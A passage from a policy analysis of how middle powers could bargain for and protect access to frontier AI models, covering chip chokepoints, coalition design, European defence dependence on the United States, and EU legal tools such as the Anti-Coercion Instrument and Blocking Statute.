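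Tom Reed, the interviewer, objected that companies would be powerless if Washington ordered a cut-off. Leicht replied that the June shutdown of Fable 5 had not broken parity, because Americans lost the model too. Americans did lose access, but the order named only foreigners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the White House was dictating which companies could use new models. Since a company can promise to lobby but cannot guarantee success, a stronger contract would also let the host run its own fallback models on some of the centre's chips whenever access stopped.

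### What countries have signed

No published agreement yet guarantees a country access to the best models. Leicht said in mid-2026 that the United Arab Emirates had struggled even to get permission to import chips and was in no position to ask for more. Norway's Stargate project had the beginnings of such a deal, but the parties negotiated it before access was an urgent concern, and OpenAI later withdrew from part of it.

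Anthropic agreed to explore investment in computing and energy in a memorandum with Australia, according to w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment* (2026). A critic in AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia* points out that the memorandum is not legally binding. Singapore's memorandum with Anthropic, from October, covers safety and model testing, according to Constantin's *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (2026).

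Anthropic has also reportedly agreed to a $10 billion computing deal at a former Bitcoin mine in Norway. The site should provide 121 megawatts, but it is unfinished and its financing is conditional. Channel Insider's *Anthropic’s Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway* adds that a European site does not guarantee that Anthropic's computing work or customer data will stay in Europe. It is even less of a guarantee that Norwegians will have access to Claude. The deal is worth about 2% of what Anthropic committed to spend on computing in those 11 months, so Norway could not have demanded much in return.

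### Davidson's plan and the China option

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, published a two-stage plan for middle powers with Forethought in May 2026. In the first stage, middle powers would keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves. The second stage would bind the AI itself, in case the first fails. Davidson starts from the premise that the United States needs its allies to beat China, because nobody knows which country will build superintelligence first or gain more from it.

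Davidson wants allies to demand the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces, in return for their help. They would host data centres and buy large stakes in AI companies in exchange for guarantees. They would also use so much American AI that cutting them off would be expensive, and support American foreign policy so that Washington benefits from keeping them strong. Britain and France would keep nuclear forces that could survive a first strike.

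Davidson argues that none of this gives allies much bargaining power unless they have an alternative to the United States, and that only China can provide one. He says that if the United States refused them the access they needed for their security, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside mainstream politics today.

The strongest part of the argument is that an ally needs an alternative, which fits the bargaining formula. But an ally has other ways to strengthen its position besides dealing with China. It can improve its own fallback with open models, including Chinese ones. It can also worsen the American fallback by refusing to sell an input, whether or not China buys it, though it would lose the income from those sales.

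Many allies could not credibly threaten to turn to China. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea want American protection partly because of China, and American rules could block Dutch sales to China. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it could not replace American computing for all of them. Beijing could also cut them off later. If the allies had to carry out the threat, EUV machines might help an authoritarian state gain the decisive lead they feared. That objection would be weaker if the United States had become authoritarian, but the allies would then be choosing between two authoritarian powers.

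One reader of the plan thought most middle powers were badly placed to build data centres on a large scale, and asked whether they would stay together or make separate deals with Washington. Another noted that Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm are still registered in Britain, and that governments could take them over in an emergency. Seizing DeepMind might give Britain the company's offices, but not Google's American data centres, and the researchers could leave.

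Smaller hedges are more realistic. Dubach (2026) reports in *The Rise of Middle Power Realism* that Canada reached a preliminary deal to admit 49,000 Chinese electric cars at a 6.1% tariff, compared with 100% in the United States. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency and research centre are testing Chinese open models. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India gain influence by delaying commitments, siding with each power only on some issues, and mediating between rival rules, but warns that staying unaligned is becoming harder. These hedges improve an ally's fallback options without arming China, but they would not provide a frontier model if both great powers withheld theirs.

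### The coercion shield

Leicht would use chokepoints for a narrower purpose, to protect his proposed $500 billion joint laboratory. If Washington banned chip sales to the project, the coalition would restrict EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory. He calls this threat a coercion shield.

The threat is partly aimed at Nvidia, which cannot make chips without these inputs. Nvidia could restore its supplies by persuading the US government to let it sell to one more customer. Leicht thinks the government would rather grant this modest request than risk its own chip supply.

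Leicht himself calls the shield a highly risky bet. It would use some of the coalition's best leverage to protect the laboratory, leaving less to bargain with for American models. The shield would also be weakest at the beginning. He expects the founders to be the EU, Canada and Australia, which have lithography and minerals but not memory or advanced chip factories. An American ban would stop the project's chip deliveries at once, while a European embargo on new machines would take more than a year to hurt Nvidia. The founders could respond faster by stopping service on existing machines, but that would disrupt factories in Taiwan and South Korea, whose help they would need. The shield would be much more credible if South Korea joined before the project ordered its chips.

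### Partnership or vassalage

Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine" proposes combining American AI models with European factories. According to Caffarra, who attacked the essay in October 2026, Leicht wants governments to encourage joint ventures with American laboratories and relax rules on industrial data. Each side would then have something the other needed, so neither could take all the gains.

Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, argues that an AI model built into a manufacturer's systems would take in its processes, trade secrets, customer contracts and profit margins. Once the factory relied on one model and one cloud, the manufacturer would have no good alternative, so the supplier could claim more of the profit. She argues that a contract would not prevent this for long, because circumstances change and the stronger side renegotiates. Caffarra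 calls this arrangement vassalage. In her view, it would move Europe's dependence from the cloud into the factory, and the important question is who would control the combined system once the model was built in.

Her precedent is the first generation of digital platforms. European companies built businesses on American search engines and app stores, expecting fair terms because an app store needs apps. But there were two app stores and about two million apps, so each developer needed the stores far more than the stores needed any one developer. Carmakers and machine builders are harder to replace than app developers, and several AI companies compete to serve them, so the comparison probably overstates the danger at first. The comparison would become more accurate if AI companies learned enough from European factories to run factories of their own.

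The earlier formula shows where Leicht and Caffarra disagree. Suppose integration raises the total benefit from 100 to 120 and reduces Europe's fallback from 10 to 0, while the American companies' fallback stays at 60. Europe's share rises from 25 to 30, as Leicht would expect. But if the American companies also learn from the data how to do without Europe, and their fallback rises to 80, Europe's share falls to 20. Leicht has a good case for integration that makes both sides more productive, but he relies too much on the assumption that they will need each other equally after the American companies have the data.

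Caffarra wants Europe to build its own infrastructure and models. This would protect its alternative to American AI, but European industry would fall behind if it used much weaker AI in the meantime. Manufacturers can use American models now and still limit the danger she describes by keeping their process data on their own servers, testing a second model on the same machines, and avoiding exclusive contracts. If an American laboratory refused those terms, the manufacturer would learn before signing that the laboratory wanted it to be dependent.

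## Alliances that could work without their leading member

Middle powers can bargain better as a group, but most of the groups they rely on formed around the United States. An American general commands NATO's forces, and its members use American satellites to see what an enemy is doing. Scholars of international relations have debated since the 1970s whether such groups can survive when the leading state stops leading.

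### Does cooperation need a dominant state?

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the severity of the 1930s slump on the lack of a country that would keep its markets open and lend in a crisis. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling. Other scholars developed the idea into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that states cooperate reliably only when one of them is dominant. In *The Middle Power Moment*, Patrick (2026) describes a similar gap today, in which the United States has given up its managerial role and China is unprepared and perhaps unsuited to take over.

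The theory rests on each member's temptation to let others pay. Suppose a missile-warning system costs $10 billion and brings an alliance $30 billion in benefits. A dominant member that receives 40% of the benefits gains $12 billion, so it will build the system alone. If ten equal members gain $3 billion each, none will build it alone. Any four could split the cost and each gain more than it pays, but every member would rather be one of the six that pay nothing.

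Robert Keohane agreed in *After Hegemony* (1984) that a dominant state makes institutions easier to create, but argued that they can outlast its dominance. Through institutions, members can see who is keeping their promises, negotiate new agreements more easily, and build reputations they don't want to lose. Because institutions are hard to build, states often keep ones they could not create again. In the example, four members that already run a joint budget are much more likely to pay for the system than four that have never worked together.

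Hegemonic stability theory predicts that without American leadership, allies would underfund their common defences and compete for separate deals with a great power. Keohane's argument predicts that the allies would keep NATO's headquarters and technical standards, but would struggle to start an AI coalition because they have little to build on. However, Keohane wrote mainly about economic cooperation and about a leader in relative decline. An authoritarian United States would still be strong and might try to break up any group that carried on without it.

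The Pacific trade pact CPTPP supports Keohane's view. The United States withdrew from its predecessor in January 2017, and the other 11 countries suspended 22 provisions, mostly ones Washington had wanted, and signed the rest in 2018. Emerson (2026), in *A ‘Middle Power Coalition’ and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, notes that no other state left, and Britain has since joined. But this was an easy test because Japan took over leadership, Washington did not punish anyone for staying, and the members did not have to defend each other.

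### What allies get from Washington

*Defending Europe Without the United States* (2025), from the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), estimates that replacing key parts of the American contribution to Europe's defence would cost about $1 trillion. Buying equivalent equipment would cost $226–344 billion, according to the news site Scrolli, and most of the rest would go on running it for 25 years. *Replacing US military support in Europe would cost $1T* (Coi, 2025) reports that replacing the Americans would take 25 years, but this seems to confuse the accounting period with the time needed to build the forces.

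$1 trillion over 25 years is $40 billion a year, less than a tenth of what Europe's NATO members spend on defence. The EU already plans to invest up to $1 trillion in weapons and technology by 2030, according to a factsheet from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Factories, trained staff and time are therefore bigger obstacles than money. Up to $700 billion of the planned investment is national spending "fully open to U.S. defense companies", according to the factsheet, so some of it could make Europe more dependent on the United States.

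The IISS estimate leaves out nuclear weapons, intelligence, space and cyber operations, and no source gives replacement times for every capability. The replacement times below are rough judgements based on how long similar programmes have taken.

| What Washington supplies | Cost of replacing it in Europe | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection | No agreed figure; France spends roughly €7 billion a year on its own force | 10–20 |
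| Intelligence and surveillance | $4.8 billion | 3–10 |
| Command systems | No separate figure | 3–5 |
| Satellite communications | €10.6 billion for the EU's planned IRIS² network | About 5 |
| Munitions, aircraft and other equipment | $226–344 billion | 5–10 |
| Software | No figure | 1–3 for cloud services, 15 or more for software inside American aircraft |

The $4.8 billion figure for intelligence, which includes satellites, comes from a later IISS study reported by The Edge Singapore. It looks low, since Germany alone has announced €35 billion for military space projects by 2030, although that plan also covers communications and protecting satellites from attack. The $4.8 billion also would not buy the analysts and decades of collected data that make American intelligence useful.

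NATO can change who commands its forces more easily than the systems those forces use. In February 2026 it agreed that Europeans would lead all three of its joint force commands, though an American remains the supreme commander. In 2025 it bought the Maven Smart System, AI software for analysing battlefield data, from the American company Palantir. If the US government ordered Palantir to stop supporting the software, a European commander would have to run a war with slower tools that the staff had not practised with.

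American support might also be delayed, partial or conditional, which Stewart (2026), in *A European Way of War Without the United States*, considers more realistic than no support at all. This resembles what happened with access to American AI models in 2026. It makes planning harder, because allies may not know until a crisis whether they can use American satellites or refuelling aircraft. They could prepare by running exercises that remove one American contribution at a time, without telling commanders in advance which one.

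### British and French nuclear forces

Britain has about 225 nuclear warheads and France about 290, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile. France makes its own warheads, submarines and missiles. Britain makes its warheads and submarines, but its Trident missiles come from a pool it shares with the United States, and the US Navy maintains them in the state of Georgia.

A British prime minister can launch Trident missiles without American permission, but the force depends on American help. In 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party British group, estimated that if the United States withdrew all cooperation, Britain's nuclear capability would probably last months, not years. Britain could not switch to French missiles, because the French M51 is about 20 centimetres wider than Trident and would not fit the launch tubes. A new British missile would probably take more than ten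 years to develop. That leaves France with the only nuclear force in democratic Europe that could outlast a complete break with the United States.

Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces, and declared that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has. He also invited eight European partners, including Germany, Poland and Britain, to take part in nuclear exercises and perhaps host French nuclear-capable aircraft temporarily. The French president alone would still decide whether to use France's nuclear weapons.

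Under this arrangement, allies would depend on French voters instead of American ones, and France elects a new president in April 2027. Allies would also have to believe that France would risk Paris to defend Tallinn, just as they once had to believe that the United States would risk New York. More warheads would make that only a little easier to believe. A breakthrough in finding submarines would also hurt the British and French forces before larger ones, since each country may have only one submarine on patrol.

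### Five possible structures

Allies could build on several existing groups, though none was designed for a leading member that turns authoritarian or gains a decisive AI lead.

| Structure | Members | How it decides | What members owe each other | Dependence on the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO without the US | 31 | Consensus | Help against armed attack, in whatever form each thinks necessary | Very high, for command and intelligence |
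| EU mutual-assistance clause | 27 | The attacked member asks, and each of the others chooses its help | Aid "by all the means in their power", with exceptions for neutral states | High, because most members plan their defence through NATO |
| Joint Expeditionary Force | 10, led by Britain | Each member chooses whether to join an operation | Nothing binding | High, because British forces use American intelligence |
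| EU–CPTPP link | 39 | Each bloc follows its own rules | Only dialogue so far | Moderate, because members sell so much to the US |
| AI group | Not yet founded | Could let willing members act first | Could include shared models and computing | Very high, for chips and models |

NATO would give the remaining allies the most to build on, including headquarters, common ammunition standards and decades of joint exercises. But if the United States turned authoritarian and stayed in the alliance, it could block any decision, so the other members would need another legal basis for acting together. The EU's mutual defence clause has stronger wording than NATO's. But when France invoked it after the Paris attacks of November 2015, it had to arrange help with each country separately because the EU had no command to organise a joint response. The clause also doesn't cover Britain, Norway or Canada.

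The Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of northern European countries, can move faster because it does not need every member's agreement. Britain supplies the headquarters and can act with whichever members are willing. The larger Coalition of the Willing for Ukraine works in a similar way. Emerson describes it as a group of 35 states, led by France and Britain, that formed in 2025 without relying on any existing institution. These groups suggest a middle position between Keohane and his opponents. Cooperation may not need a superpower, but it is much easier when one or two members take on most of the work.

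An EU–CPTPP link would have economic rather than military power. Emerson calculates that the two blocs account for 30% of world trade and over half of America's trade, and suggests that merely discussing joint retaliation might restrain an aggressive great power. If America cut off their access to AI, the blocs could in principle respond with tariffs or restrictions on American cloud companies. So far, ministers have met to discuss reforming the World Trade Organization, a much smaller commitment than agreeing to share the cost of a trade war.

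An AI group could start from the international network of government institutes that test AI models. Britain coordinates the network, and its nine members other than the United States could keep sharing test methods on their own. But they would have less to test if American companies stopped giving them early access to new models.

*Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends small groups whose members specialise in different parts of the supply chain. One example is optical components for AI chips, where the companies include France's Soitec, Israel's Tower Semiconductor, Sweden's Sivers and America's Lumentum. Sivers and Lumentum both make lasers, so a group that wanted to do without the United States could start by finding out whether Sivers could expand quickly enough to replace an American supplier.

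Several groups could share this work. Northern European forces could prepare to fight together, the EU could supply money and trade measures, and a smaller group could keep backup AI models and servers ready. A country could then join one group without joining the others, but someone would still have to coordinate them in a crisis.

### Carney's diplomacy and the Montréal summit

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has done more than any other leader to promote cooperation between middle powers. He told the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 that middle powers must act together "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu" (Dyer, *Mark Carney's campaign for middle powers*, 2026). *Beyond the Carney Moment* (Oxford Political Review, 2026) credits the speech with turning "middle power" from a description into a political doctrine.

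Carney favours "variable geometry", in which different groups of countries handle different problems, over one new organisation. According to Emerson, Carney told the Australian parliament in March that these problems could include defence, rare earths, trade, digital technology and AI, and financial markets. Canada says it made more than 20 economic and defence agreements in the year to September (IANS's *Middle powers push back against rival blocs* (2026)). It also joined SAFE, an EU programme of loans for buying weapons, and the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) says it is the first non-European country to do so.

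In September, Carney and the leaders of the European Council, Brazil and Kenya launched Partners for Multilateralism, a "flexible, open framework" for reforming the United Nations and other bodies (The Brussels Times, *Global summit with EU unveils new alliance for reforming UN*, 2026). The Lowy Institute's *P4M* criticises leaders for inventing new forums when the institution they need already exists.

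Ideas for a middle power charter are still general. Emerson would have Canada and the EU invite a core group to draft principles on ten subjects and publish them as a manifesto that other countries could join. He sees no current push to make the group formal. *Should Canada Lead a Global Middle Power Trade, Security and Digital Alliance?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, suggests that universities and research institutes begin the work, since a proposal from governments might provoke reprisals. Starting this way would be safer, but a charter of principles would do little in a crisis unless governments also promised to share specific things, such as computing power or ammunition.

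Canada and the EU went further at their summit in Montréal on 30 October, but they described the result differently. *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) says that Canada is becoming the EU's first "Associate Member". The joint statement avoids that term and promises only to define an "ever-closer association" by the 2027 summit, according to *What is Canada's EU "associate member"?* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua cites a Politico report that Germany, France, Italy and Greece had objected to the term.

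In *What Canada’s Associate Membership in the EU Is and Is Not*, Popova (2026) expects Canada's cabinet to negotiate with the European Commission in March 2027 and Carney to formalise the agreement with EU leaders in June. Canada and the EU would each keep their own sovereignty and help protect the other's, whereas EU members pool some of theirs.

Canada has already joined the EU's supercomputing programme, which gives Canadian researchers and companies access to the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany. The two sides have also finished the main negotiations on a digital trade agreement. In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) promised to work together on AI infrastructure, including cloud services, computing, data and models. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, which is enough for useful research but far too few to keep an AI laboratory at the frontier, and it depends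 on American hardware.

Before the summit, Trump said that Canada's plan might be a "hostile act" and warned that Europe could face tariffs if he decided it was, according to Associated Press' *Canada expects to seal a deal in June* (2026). The summit went ahead anyway. Analysts cited by Xinhua attribute the weaker wording to European governments' fear that a new kind of membership would complicate their relations with Ukraine, which wants to join fully, and with Norway and Switzerland, which have their own special arrangements.

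### How a great power could split the group

A great power can break up a coalition that needs every member by offering one of them a better private deal. Suppose six countries would each gain $5 billion from a joint plan that fails if any of them leaves. The great power could pay one member $6 billion to leave and destroy $30 billion in benefits. If the coalition had eight members and needed only five, the great power would have to win over four, which would cost $24 billion at $6 billion each.

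Spare members also protect a coalition against ordinary changes of mind. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of staying, independently of the others. A coalition that needs all six of its members then has a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of keeping them. A coalition of eight that needs any five has a more than 99% chance of keeping enough.

In practice, defections are correlated because the same tariff threat or military crisis reaches every member at once. Each departure also makes the coalition less useful to those who remain, and the great power can time its pressure for when several governments are weak. Suppose, for example, that there is a one in five chance of a crisis in which each member stays with a probability of only 0.6. Otherwise, each stays with a probability of 0.975, so the average is still 0.9.

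| Coalition | Holds if members decide independently | Holds if a common crisis is possible | Holds during the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six members, all essential | 53% | 70% | 5% |
| Any five of eight | 99.5% | 92% | 59% |

The six-member coalition does better on average when members defect at the same time, because its losses fall in one bad year instead of being spread over several. But it almost never survives the crisis it was created for. The larger coalition is far stronger, though it still fails in about four in ten crises. Governments should therefore judge a coalition by how it would perform in a crisis rather than by attendance at its summits.

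When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, its allies negotiated separately. Britain made a deal in May that set a basic tariff of 10%. In July, Japan, the EU and South Korea each settled for 15%. Together they accounted for a large share of American trade, but each feared being the last without a deal, and Washington had threatened to answer retaliation with higher tariffs.

A coalition can discourage defection by compensating members that the great power punishes, or by requiring deposits that members lose if they leave. It can also keep copies of AI models and spare servers in more countries than it needs. But no other country can replace Dutch lithography machines, and few can replace Korean memory chips. A great power would probably approach the Netherlands and South Korea first, so the other members have reason to give them the best terms and the most protection.

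### The case against a coalition

In *Can Middle Powers Gel?*, Shidore (2026) sees several barriers to a middle-power coalition. Higgott (2026) describes today's middle powers as pragmatic states that choose between the major powers one issue at a time. This would help them form temporary groups, but it is a poor basis for a promise to stand together years later. For example, after war broke out with Iran in 2026, middle powers did not cooperate to protect their common interests, even though Canada could have organised a shared assessment of energy supplies and shortages (Kritik Bakis, *Where Are Mark Carney’s Middle Powers?*, 2026).

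The middle powers also disagree about China. Franklin (2026) argues that the rift with Washington could make Britain and the EU more credible in AI safety talks with Beijing, since China has had little reason to trust countries so closely tied to American military plans. Japan and Taiwan might see those talks as a sign that Europe would not support them.

Some critics oppose a formal coalition even if it could work. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has argued that such a coalition would make the world more dangerous by speeding up the break-up of the liberal order, according to IntelliNews' *Carney leads middle power coalition drive as CANZUK gains traction*. If the United States remained democratic, a coalition built to exclude it might drive it further away. That risk is a good reason to keep membership open to the United States, but it does little to justify having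 no backup.

Asian allies have the most to lose from angering the United States. Japan hosts about 55,000 American troops, and both Japan and South Korea face nuclear-armed neighbours. Macron's offer does not cover them, and European forces are too small and too far away to replace American ones. About three-quarters of South Koreans told pollsters in 2025 that they wanted their country to develop nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea could each do so, but the years before the weapons were ready would be very dangerous.

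This dependence makes a single worldwide alliance unlikely while American protection lasts. Japan and South Korea could still help to test models, share open-weight backups and store spare chips, all of which they can present as protection against accidents. European countries and Canada would have to lead any retaliation. This division would keep the Asian members in the group, but the coalition could not threaten to withhold Korean memory chips when that threat would be most useful.

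Another objection is that governments do not hold the technology. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private companies are now geopolitical actors in their own right, noting that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP. The comparison overstates Nvidia's power, because market value reflects expected future profits, while GDP measures one year's output. The American government also showed in June that it could make Anthropic switch off its best models within hours.

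Newman's argument is stronger for middle powers because they cannot give American companies such orders. A coalition could at best command companies based in its own countries, such as ASML, SK Hynix and Mistral. Its governments would need to know before a crisis whether their laws allow this.

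## Laws and agreements that can be prepared in advance

In a crisis, a government can give orders to companies such as ASML or Mistral only if the law already allows it, and parliaments usually pass laws more slowly than crises unfold. The EU has gone furthest in preparing such rules. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument (ACI), in force since December 2023, lets the EU retaliate when a foreign government uses trade to dictate EU policy. But the procedure can take more than a year, while Anthropic's best models went offline within five hours of an American order in June 2026.

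### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines economic coercion as a foreign government restricting trade or investment, or threatening to, in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or abandon a particular act. Officials must also consider the measure's severity, whether it is part of a pattern, and whether the foreign government has a legitimate concern that other countries recognise.

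The June order would probably have failed this test. It restricted trade in a service, but the US government demanded nothing in return for lifting it and could have cited security as a legitimate concern. The US government had also not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared, so the EU would have had to establish the facts without seeing it.

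If a case qualifies, the European Commission first examines it. The Council, where ministers from the member states vote, must then confirm that coercion exists by a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission then negotiates with the foreign government and decides whether retaliation is necessary. A committee of national officials must approve any retaliation by another qualified majority, because the regulation bars the Commission from acting if the committee is deadlocked.

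| Step | Who decides | Normal limit | Latest end if begun on 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the facts | Commission | 4 months | 12 October 2026 |
| Confirm that coercion exists | Council | 10 weeks | 21 December 2026 |
| Negotiate and assess the need to respond | Commission | 6 months | 21 June 2027 |
| Approve the measures | Committee of member states | None stated | – |
| Wait before the measures apply | Commission | 3 months | 21 September 2027 |

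The time limits add up to about 15 months, roughly 2,400 times as long as Anthropic's shutdown took. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, the Commission would have been less than a sixth of the way through its examination.

Each of these periods can be shorter, however. If a foreign government has only made a threat, the EU can approve its response in advance, to take effect on the day the government carries out the threat. The EU can also skip the final warning in justified cases. If member states agreed, they could probably finish the procedure in weeks.

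The regulation lists ten types of measure, including tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts, and weaker protection for intellectual property. The EU could use it to restrict American cloud services, even those sold through a European subsidiary. The EU could also stop exports of chipmaking machines, since the list covers goods subject to export control. But the response must not exceed the injury to the EU. Anthropic's older models kept running in June, so the EU could have proved only a small amount of damage.

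### Greenland and the missing majority

The EU has never used the ACI. It came closest in January 2026, when Trump threatened an extra 10% tariff on goods from eight European countries to get control of Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory. This threat fits the legal definition of coercion much better than the June order does, because it was combined with a demand. *Positioning the Anti-Coercion Instrument in the Greenland Crisis* (von Daniels, 2026) described how a case could proceed. President Macron urged the EU to use the instrument. Most of the 27 governments were sceptical, according to PBS's *What you need to know about the EU's 'trade bazooka'* (2026).

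The EU had also drafted tariffs on €93 billion of American goods during the 2025 trade dispute and then suspended them. It could have imposed these much sooner than any measure under the ACI. Trump soon withdrew his threat, but share prices had fallen and he had just met NATO's secretary general, so it is impossible to tell how much the prospect of European retaliation contributed.

The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* suggests why the instrument has not been used. It counts 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The countries that were targeted or especially exposed did not make up a qualified majority in any of them. The broadest episode involved seven countries, and 12 members do not appear in the data. Governments that have not been harmed therefore have to vote for a step that could bring retaliation against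 their own exporters.

The Observatory proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion exists, so that member states would vote only on the response. It also proposes published indicators that would oblige the Commission to open an examination. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, agree that the obstacle is political, but this is not independent support because Schaupp also wrote the Observatory's paper.

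### A faster European tool

The Commission was due to propose an additional tool, ReadyEU, on 9 December 2026. Like the ACI, it would allow tariffs, export restrictions and limits on services. But it would require only a serious and imminent threat, without proof of coercion or of damage to European industry, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *EU preparing ReadyEU to implement rapid tariffs, export blocking* (2026). It would also cover threats to critical infrastructure and essential supplies, so an order like the one in June might qualify if lawyers accepted AI as an essential supply.

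ReadyEU's bigger change is that the Commission could act unless a qualified majority of member states objected. Under the ACI, Germany, Italy, Spain and any fourth country can block a response, because the other members have less than 65% of the EU's population. With this change, the same four could let a response go ahead even if all the others opposed it.

National governments may not accept this. China Money Network's *EU Targets China Dependencies With New Trade and Economic Security Package* (2026) reports that they will probably seek more influence when the proposal reaches the Council. China threatened retaliation while the Commission was still considering the idea, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026). The tool could also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong, because it would target their government's conduct.

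A single country can move faster. On 4 March 2025 the United States imposed tariffs on Canada, and Canada's cabinet answered the same day with tariffs on C$30 billion of American goods. It could act that quickly because Canadian law lets ministers impose such tariffs by order. British law also lets ministers change tariffs during a dispute, but in 2025 Britain chose to negotiate.

Japan and South Korea have focused on coping with shortages. Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 lets the government pay companies to secure supplies of critical products, including chips and cloud software. A South Korean law in force since June 2024 set up an early-warning system for supply chains and a fund to support them. Both laws would help with stockpiling chips but were not written to deal with losing access to a foreign AI model.

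### The Blocking Statute

The EU's older defence is the Blocking Statute of 1996, which lists certain American sanctions laws and forbids European companies to obey them. It also bars European courts from enforcing those laws and lets companies sue for damage the sanctions cause. The EU adopted it against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and extended it in 2018 after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran.

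European companies left Iran anyway, because losing American customers and dollars would have cost them far more than breaking European law. The French bank BNP Paribas had agreed in 2014 to pay the United States almost $9 billion for violating sanctions. In Germany, the maximum fine for violating the Blocking Statute is €500,000. The European Court of Justice weakened the statute further in 2021, in a case about Deutsche Telekom, which earned about half its revenue in the United States and had decided to cut off an Iranian bank. The court ruled that judges must consider whether obeying the statute would cause a company disproportionate losses.

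Canada has had more success in a smaller dispute. In 1997 the Canadian branch of Walmart removed Cuban-made pyjamas from its shelves to comply with the American embargo, then put them back after the Canadian government began investigating under its own blocking law. But Walmart had little money at stake.

The Commission could add American export controls on AI to the European list. A European cloud company that cut off a French ministry on American orders would then be breaking European law. This would help only if the company already had a copy of the model, because no European court could force Anthropic to provide access from its American servers. More companies would also face conflicting American and European laws. In *Europe and US Need a Plan for Economic Friendly Fire*, Hlaváček (2026) already expects new American sanctions legislation to clash with the EU's anti-coercion rules.

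### Paying for an ally's resistance

In 2022 Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, and Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, proposed an "economic Article 5", named after the alliance's mutual defence clause. Democracies would treat economic coercion of one as coercion of all and support the victim together. The proposal was aimed at Russia and China and relied on American membership. Rasmussen later suggested a group without the United States, consisting of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand.

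An ally's promise to retaliate on another country's behalf is hard to believe, because the ally can save money by breaking it. A promise to compensate the victim is easier to believe if the allies pay into a fund beforehand. Suppose a great power demands a concession that would cost one ally $6 billion and threatens tariffs that would cost it $10 billion. Without help, the ally gives in because conceding costs less. If ten partners have already put $500 million each into a fund for the victim, resisting costs the ally only $5 billion, so it can refuse.

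The great power could respond by raising the threatened damage to $14 billion. With the same fund, resisting would then cost the ally $9 billion, and it would again give in. Compensation alone therefore works only against moderate pressure. Stopping severe pressure also requires threatening to hurt the great power, which brings back the problem of allies who would rather stay out.

Lithuania's experience shows how little support is available now. China blocked most Lithuanian exports in late 2021 after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under Taiwan's own name. The Commission approved €130 million in aid, but this was Lithuania's own money. The EU also brought a case at the World Trade Organization but suspended it in January 2024. According to China Money Network, the new package's solidarity mechanism for such cases will consist of a paper urging governments to help one another. The 12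 members missing from the Observatory's data have the least reason to pay into a fund.

If an AI model were withdrawn and nobody else sold one as good, money would be a poor substitute. Members of an agreement on AI should therefore promise a fixed number of server hours and engineers who can set up a replacement. They would be more likely to deliver if the agreement named the event that triggers this aid, the amount each member owes and the person who can release it.

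### When a treaty partner changes character

NATO cannot expel a member that stops being a democracy. Some other organisations can suspend or expel one, but how well this works varies widely.

| Organisation | What it can do | Votes needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under Article 7 | Suspend voting and other rights | All other members must find a serious breach | Poland and Hungary faced proceedings, but neither lost its vote |
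| Council of Europe | Suspend or expel | Two-thirds | It expelled Russia 20 days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
| Organization of American States | Suspend | Two-thirds | It suspended Honduras six days after the 2009 coup |

The two quick decisions followed an invasion and a coup, which were clearly not ordinary politics, and each needed the support of only two-thirds of the members. In the EU, by contrast, Poland and Hungary could each promise to veto action against the other. The EU had more effect when it withheld money, which requires only a qualified majority.

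General treaty law also allows states to suspend a treaty after a material breach, which means that a party has repudiated the treaty or violated a provision essential to its purpose. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties can unanimously suspend the treaty with the offender. A party that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without the others' agreement. Except in cases of special urgency, that party must give at least three months' notice.

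An authoritarian turn would be weak grounds for this. NATO kept Portugal and Greece as members while they were dictatorships, so Washington could argue that members never treated democracy as essential, even though the North Atlantic Treaty commits them to strengthening their "free institutions". The United States has also not ratified the Vienna Convention, although it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

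An ally might instead claim a fundamental change of circumstances. Hungary tried this when it left a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, arguing that the end of communism had transformed the political conditions behind the treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997 because those conditions were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose.

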